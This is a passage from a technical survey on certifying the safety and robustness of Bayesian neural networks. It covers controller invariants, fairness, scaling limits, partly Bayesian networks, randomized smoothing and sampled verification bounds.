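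For unlimited time, they need an invariant: a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can't leave as long as the weights are in the box. If the system starts in such a set, it is still there after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. They represent the set by a second, ordinary network $g$ as the states with $g(x) \ge 0$, and find it in a loop:

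1. Train $g$ to be positive on sampled starting states and negative on sampled unsafe states.
2. Use a solver to look for a state in the set from which some weights in the box lead out of it.
3. If there is none, look for a starting state outside the set or an unsafe state inside it.
4. If any search finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and train $g$ again. Otherwise the proof is complete.

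After a success, they enlarge the box and repeat the loop. The algorithm returns "unsafe" if time runs out, but this only means that it found no proof of safety.

The invariant holds for any choice of weights within the box, whether the system draws new weights at every step or always keeps the same ones. This guarantee therefore avoids the problem with the reach-avoid bounds.

### What restricting the posterior changes

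Lechner and colleagues tested an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum with piecewise linear dynamics, and a collision-avoidance task. The table gives the largest box they could prove safe, in standard deviations on either side of the mean. The last column, calculated from the formula for a truncated normal distribution, shows how much of each weight's original standard deviation remains.

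| Task | State variables | Bayesian layers | Half-width | Time (s) | Spread left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | All but the first | 2 | 760 | 88% |
| Linear system | 2 | All | 0.5 | 96 | 28% |
| Pendulum | 2 | All but the first | 2 | 40 | 88% |
| Pendulum | 2 | All | 1.5 | 877 | 74% |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | All but the first | 2 | 154 | 88% |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | All | 1.5 | 225 | 74% |

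These results depend on training with counterexamples. Without it, only one of the six searches succeeded, for a half-width of 0.2 standard deviations. They also depend on an initial phase in which $g$ learns from random states labelled safe or unsafe by simulation. When Lechner and colleagues omitted this phase, both collision-avoidance searches failed.

The certificate applies to the altered BNN. With only 100 uncertain weights, a box that keeps each weight within two standard deviations of its mean contains less than 1% of the original posterior, so nearly every network drawn from the original BNN lies outside the proven set. Sampling whole networks and rejecting those outside the box would therefore waste most draws. If the weights are independent, one can instead redraw each weight separately until it falls in its interval, which takes about 1.05 draws per weight on average.

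The altered BNN lacks the unusual networks that would have expressed much of the original's uncertainty. For the linear system with all layers Bayesian, little of the original spread remains. The network at the posterior mean also lies in the box and has the same safety guarantee, so someone who needs only a safe controller could use that network alone. Randomness is more useful during training, when a controller has to try different actions to improve. Lechner and colleagues propose sampling controllers from the safe box during training and keeping each update of the mean inside it, but they don't test this in their benchmarks.

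The assumption of exact dynamics limits the approach more than the truncation does. The Gaussian noise in the reach-avoid model could eventually push the system out of any bounded set, so no bounded invariant would exist. A guarantee for unlimited time requires noise with a known maximum and an invariant that holds for all noise up to that maximum.

### Individual fairness

Individual fairness means that similar people get similar predictions. For a network that scores loan applications, it requires

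$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{whenever } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon,$$

where the distance $d$ ignores protected attributes such as sex. Two applicants who differ only in sex are then at distance zero, and their scores may differ by at most δ.

Wicker and colleagues note in the 2023 preprint that a pair $T$, $S$ can express this property, but they test only robustness and uncertainty. $T$ would contain all applicants within ε of a given applicant, with sex free to vary, and $S$ would contain all scores within δ/2 of a fixed value. Any two scores in $S$ differ by at most δ, so a proof for this $T$ and $S$ would establish fairness among the applicants in $T$. A guarantee for the whole population would need to cover every pair of similar applicants, which doubles the number of inputs.

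For a BNN, comparing each sampled network's score with a fixed value can count a network as unfair even if it treats all applicants alike. If the fixed value is the averaged score of 0.6 and δ is 0.1, a sampled network that gives every applicant 0.9 counts as a violation. To measure $P_{\text{safe}}$ for fairness properly, one would run two copies of each sampled network with the same weights, one per applicant, and bound the difference between their outputs. Interval bounds would be loose here because they don't account for the shared weights.

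It also matters whether the guarantee covers the averaged score or the individual networks. If half of the networks score men 0.2 higher than otherwise identical women and the other half do the reverse, the averaged score is fair. But a lender that draws one network per application would discriminate every time, against men or women depending on the draw.

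## How large a network can be certified, and what sets the limit?

The largest BNN with a non-trivial certificate has about 1.9 million random weights, but its certificate covers only a truncated posterior and changes of 0.001 per pixel. The largest with a certificate for a full Gaussian posterior has about 670,000. The table shows the largest networks for each method and what the method guaranteed. The results for fixed boxes come from the 2023 preprint by Wicker and colleagues, those for growing boxes from Batten and colleagues, those for the dual from Berrada and colleagues, and those for BNN-DP from Adams and colleagues. The last row shows the robust training method from 2021.

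| Method and data | Network | Weights | Inputs | ε | Guarantee | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boxes, collision avoidance | 1x125 | 1,255, all random | 4 | 0.016 to 0.05 | $P_{\text{safe}}$, not supported by the stated settings | 0.54 s |
| Fixed boxes, MNIST | 1x128 | 101,770, all random | 784 | 0.075 | Averaged prediction, not supported | 24.8 s on one core |
| Fixed boxes, traffic signs | Two convolutional layers, one fully connected | 471,000, all random | 2,352 | 0.008 | Averaged prediction, not supported | 34.2 s |
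| Growing boxes, MNIST | 2x512 | 669,706, all random | 784 | 0.001 | $P_{\text{safe}}$, average bound 26.1% | Only relative times |
| Dual, MNIST | 2x1024 | 1,863,690, all random | 784 | 0.001 | Averaged prediction for 42.4% of images, truncated posterior | 531 s |
| Dual, CIFAR-10 | Four convolutional layers, two fully connected | 524,000 fixed, dropout on 128 neurons | 3,072 | 0.001 | AUC of at least 29.5% for detecting unfamiliar images | 420 s |
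| BNN-DP, Fashion-MNIST | 1x512 | 407,050, all random | 784 | 0.009 on average | Averaged decision, full posterior | About 22 s, averaged over sizes |
| Averaged IBP bounds, MNIST | 1x512 | 407,050 per sampled network, all fixed | 784 | 0.1 | Average of a fixed list, up to 75% of images | One IBP pass per network |

The two largest fully random networks are close to deterministic. Batten and colleagues report that the six MNIST networks from 2020 have posterior standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$, so the networks sampled from each posterior are almost identical. Their own two networks with broader posteriors have standard deviations of about $10^{-3}$, and the larger has only 141,910 weights.

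Some published network sizes are also wrong. Berrada and colleagues list 2,000 weights for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, which has 118,282. They list 11.8 million neurons for their largest convolutional network, but the architecture they describe has about 92,000. The neuron counts for this network and its two smaller versions are all exactly 128 times too large, probably because they were multiplied by a batch size or by the width of the dense layer.

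### Loose bounds come before long running times

The methods start to return useless bounds while they are still fast. Most of the times in the table are under ten minutes, and a user with a computing cluster could wait much longer. Growing boxes gave 0.0% for the 2x1024 network, and BNN-DP gave a gap of 69 for a robot arm network with three hidden layers, in a set of experiments that averaged 13 seconds per input.

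Running times depend heavily on the implementation and the hardware. For collision avoidance, Wicker and colleagues needed 0.073 seconds per input with HMC, about a seventh of the time for variational inference, because boxes around HMC samples don't overlap and need no correction. Berrada and colleagues tried plain intervals for the products of weights and activations, which hardly changed the guarantees. The time fell from 79 to 14 seconds for the smaller MNIST network but rose from seven minutes to almost two and a half hours for the largest convolutional network, although intervals normally take less computation.

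Four causes limit the size of the network, and they affect different methods.

**The number of random weights** limits methods that enclose the weights in a box. If the box's half-width is fixed, the share of the posterior inside it shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. A small increase in half-width is enough to offset this. To hold 90% of the posterior, a box centred at the mean needs a half-width of 4.9 standard deviations for 101,770 weights and 5.9 for 25 million.

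The wider box loosens the bounds on each neuron because, as in the earlier example with 100 bright pixels, it has to allow for all the weights being at their upper ends together. For a neuron with $m$ inputs of equal size, this exaggerates the shift in its sum by a factor of $\sqrt m$, which is 32 for the second layer of the 2x1024 network. With inputs of size 1 and a half-width of 5.4 standard deviations, the box allows a shift in that layer of 0.06 if each weight's standard deviation is $10^{-5}$ and 5.5 if it is $10^{-3}$. Box methods can therefore cope with large networks only if the posterior is very narrow. The dual has the same problem to a lesser extent, since it averages over the weights but takes the possible range of each neuron from a weight box. BNN-DP mostly avoids the problem by working with the distribution of each neuron's sum.

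**Bounds get looser with depth and width** in every method that propagates them, including verifiers for ordinary networks. A linear network with random weights shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each layer has $m$ neurons and independent normal weights with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$, which keeps typical values at the same scale from layer to layer. If every input can change by ε, an output can change by about $0.8\sqrt m\,\varepsilon$, regardless of depth. IBP, however, multiplies the interval by about $0.8\sqrt m$ at every layer. With 256 neurons per layer, each layer after the first makes the IBP interval about 13 times wider relative to the true range.

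LBP is exact for this linear example because it tracks how the layers depend on the same inputs. It loses precision at ReLUs that may be either active or inactive, and at products with uncertain weights. BNN-DP replaces curved functions with linear ones at each layer. On MNIST, with 64 neurons per layer, its certified radius falls from 0.0150 to 0.0073 and then to 0.0032 as the number of hidden layers rises from one to three. Widening a single hidden layer from 64 to 512 neurons reduces the radius only to 0.0131. Some of the decline with depth may be a real loss of robustness, since these are different networks and nobody knows their true radii.

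**The difficulty of verifying even one fixed network** matters most for methods that need an exact answer for each sampled network. Finding a counterexample for a fixed network is NP-complete. Because of this difficulty, Cardelli and colleagues let the adversary change only a small part of each image. If a verifier needed 1,000 seconds per network, checking 1,060 sampled networks one after another would take about 12 days for a single image. Boxes, the dual and BNN-DP use bound propagation, which runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty loosens their bounds rather than lengthening their running times. The mixed-integer program that Lechner and colleagues use for controllers is exact but slow.

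**The number of outputs** affects sampling methods and the treatment of the softmax. The number of samples RAC-BNN needs to enclose most outputs grows linearly with the number of outputs and directions. At settings that needed 665 samples for two outputs, its formula gives about 95,000 for 1,000 classes with two directions per class, which is feasible. Estimating the whole output distribution in Wasserstein distance is infeasible, because halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many samples. RAC-BNN avoids this by reducing the output to one score.

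A large number of classes also rules out the dual's exact softmax step, but not the looser intervals that BNN-DP uses.

### Ordinary networks and current practice

Verifiers for ordinary networks can handle much larger ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reported verifying networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. The 2022 verification competition included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with about 138 million weights, in queries that let the adversary change anything from a single input value to all of them. The queries with few changed values are far easier, and including a network in a benchmark doesn't mean that verifiers can prove much about it. In the 2026 competition, the best tool left thousands of queries undecided even on classifiers trained to be certifiable.

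The number of weights also isn't a good measure of how hard a network is to verify when the weights are fixed. A verifier treats a fixed weight as a known number, so the difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs the adversary can switch on or off. In a BNN, each random weight is an additional unknown.

Uncertainty methods are now routinely tested on much larger networks. For example, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the base model. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and usually takes 150,528 input values. That is nearly 40 times as many weights and 192 times as many inputs as the largest network in the table with a certificate for a full Gaussian posterior.

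In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, a single ordinary network did very well at rejecting the images it was likely to get wrong. Several methods clearly beat it at recognising unfamiliar images, including deep ensembles, which average a few separately trained networks. For the rejection task, they conclude that how a method builds its ensemble seems to matter more than how it represents uncertainty. This is encouraging for certification, because an ensemble consists of a few fixed networks, so certifying it requires no weight boxes.

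No certificate for a fully Bayesian network of ImageNet size seems to have appeared by October 2026. RAC-BNN is the main newer method, and its guarantees cover random inputs rather than adversarial ones.

### Making only the last layers Bayesian

A common compromise is to train ordinary lower layers and put a posterior only on the last one or two. If only the last layer is random, much of the extra difficulty disappears. Let $z(x)$ be the values that the fixed layers produce, and let the last layer have mean weights $M$ and mean biases $b$. The averaged output in regression is

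$$\mathbb{E}[f^w(x)] = M\,z(x) + b,$$

which is the output of one ordinary network. A standard verifier can certify it without any loss, whatever the spread of the posterior.

The same holds for the decision between two classes if the posterior is Gaussian. The difference between the two scores is then normal at every input, and the averaged probability of a class exceeds one half exactly when its mean score is higher than the other's. So the BNN makes the same decision as its mean network, and the posterior only changes how confident it is.

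With three classes, the spread of the scores can change the decision. Suppose two classes have fixed scores of 1 and 0.95, and the third has a normally distributed score with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 10. The mean network picks the first class. But the third class's score is often far above the others, which brings the averaged probabilities to about 0.27, 0.26 and 0.47. The BNN therefore picks the third class. In such cases, a verifier has to bound the variances of the scores as well as their means.

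$P_{\text{safe}}$ also becomes easier to bound. Each input in $T$ imposes linear conditions on the last layer's weights, so the set of safe weights is convex, unlike the region below a hyperbola in the example with two random layers. There are also fewer random weights. A last layer from 128 neurons to 10 classes has 1,290 weights and biases, and a box extending 3.9 standard deviations either side of the mean holds 90% of their posterior. This helps less for ImageNet, where the last layer of ResNet-50 has about two million.

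Published results for partly Bayesian networks are still poor. The best average bound for Batten and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was the 35.6% mentioned earlier. Its three random layers are consecutive, so the uncertain weights still multiply each other. The convolutional network from Berrada and colleagues has random dropout just before the last layer, but bound propagation alone guaranteed an AUC of 0%. Fixed layers can still be hard to verify, and they probably cause much of the looseness in its bound.

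The drawback of fixing layers is that the BNN no longer represents uncertainty about their weights. If those layers map a shoe to the same values as a handwritten 3, every sampled last layer will treat it as a 3, and the BNN will be as confident as it is for the digit. An adversary could search for such inputs. A certificate for the averaged prediction would still be valid, but that prediction would reflect less Bayesian uncertainty.

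### Verifying a fixed average

Another way to avoid random weights is to draw $M$ networks once and always average their outputs. The result is one ordinary network whose hidden layers are those of the $M$ networks side by side, with no connections between them. For 30 draws of the 1x128 MNIST network, it has 3,840 hidden neurons and about 3.1 million weights, which is within the range of existing verifiers. For 30 draws of ResNet-50, it would have about 770 million weights.

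Regression requires no new theory because the final step is linear. In classification, the average comes after the softmax, so verifiers that normally compare raw scores also need linear bounds on the softmax. Adams and colleagues note that their dynamic programming also applies here, by computing piecewise linear bounds on a weighted sum of fixed networks and passing them backwards through the layers.

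The work need not grow faster than $M$, because one can run LBP on each network separately, average the resulting linear functions, and then look for the worst input. For example, suppose $x$ lies in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, and the lower bounds on the true class's probability are $0.6 + 2x$ for one network and $0.6 - 2x$ for another. Each bound has a minimum of 0.4, so averaging the minima gives 0.4 and the proof fails. Averaging the functions first gives 0.6 for every $x$, which certifies the decision.

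This is better than averaging each network's IBP bounds, as the 2021 work on robust training did. The only propagation it requires is one LBP run per network. Exact verification is much harder, because the verifier may have to consider combinations of ReLU states across all $M$ networks.

The certificate applies only to the networks in the chosen list. Adding an ordinary sampling error bound doesn't extend it to the full posterior, because that bound holds only for an input fixed in advance. The adversary chooses $x$ after the networks are drawn and can look for an input where the sample differs from the posterior. A guarantee for the full posterior would need either an error bound that holds for all inputs in $T$ at once or the average of each network's own minimum.

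This loses nothing for a system that really uses a fixed list, because the certificate describes exactly what the system computes. A short list does represent the posterior less well. Surprisingly, there seem to be no large-scale results of this kind for BNNs from 2025 or 2026, even though the necessary methods exist.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and averages the predictions. It needs no access to the weights, so it can be applied to the averaged prediction of a BNN of any size. Let $g_w(x)$ be the probability that network $w$ gives to a class, and define the smoothed probability

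$$\bar g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[g_w(x + \xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is normal noise with standard deviation ν in every input coordinate. The standard theorem for randomized smoothing then gives, for any change Δ to the input,

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar g(x)) - \frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\nu}\right) \le\ \bar g(x+\Delta)\ \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar g(x)) + \frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\nu}\right).$$

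The formula assumes only that the function being smoothed lies between 0 and 1, as the averaged probability does. The smoothed average changes fastest when this function is 1 on one side of a plane perpendicular to Δ and 0 on the other, and the formula is exact in that case.

If $\bar g(x)$ is above one half, the class keeps its majority under any change whose $\ell_2$ norm (straight-line length) is less than $\nu\,\Phi^{-1}(\bar g(x))$. With ν = 0.25 and a smoothed probability of 0.9, this radius is 0.32. The upper limit can also certify uncertainty. For the same ν, if no class has a smoothed probability above 0.25, none can exceed 0.4 after a change of length 0.1.

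To estimate $\bar g(x)$, one draws new noise and a new network for each run and averages the class probabilities over all runs. One network per noisy image is enough. With 10,000 runs, the one-sided sampling error is about 0.015 at 99% confidence, regardless of the number of weights or the shape of the posterior.

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed predictor, so the deployed system has to add the noise too. The BNN must also classify noisy images well, which usually requires training with noise and lowers accuracy on clean images. More noise gives a larger certified radius for the same smoothed probability but makes that probability harder to achieve. The spread of the sampled outputs reflects both the noise and the posterior, so it no longer directly measures uncertainty about the weights.

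The guarantee is also weak for the $\ell_\infty$ changes used elsewhere. A change of ε in all $d$ inputs has length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the radius of 0.32 covers ε = 0.011 on MNIST but only 0.0008 on ImageNet, less than a quarter of a brightness step. The MNIST value is close to what BNN-DP certifies for networks with one hidden layer. Smoothing has a clear advantage for deeper networks because its bound doesn't loosen with depth. Researchers have applied smoothing to ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but there seem to be no published certificates for the posterior predictive of a BNN.

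### Accepting statistical bounds for the original BNN

Sampling networks from the posterior and verifying each one doesn't require changing the predictor. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of weights, so this method can give a useful lower bound for BNNs up to about the size of the largest ordinary network of the same architecture that a verifier can handle. The checks are independent and can run in parallel.

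Published experiments have left this potential mostly unused. Cardelli and colleagues' traffic-sign network is larger than any in the table, but their attacks gave no lower bound for it. A sound verifier might have left nearly all of the sampled networks undecided, because they had not been trained to be verifiable.

Robust training could help by making each sampled network easier to verify. IBP is fast enough to check several hundred samples. Unlike weight boxes, sampling allows a broad posterior as long as most of the sampled networks are individually robust. The resulting guarantee about the posterior has a small chance of being false. For a network with a million random weights, that seems more useful than a sound bound of zero.
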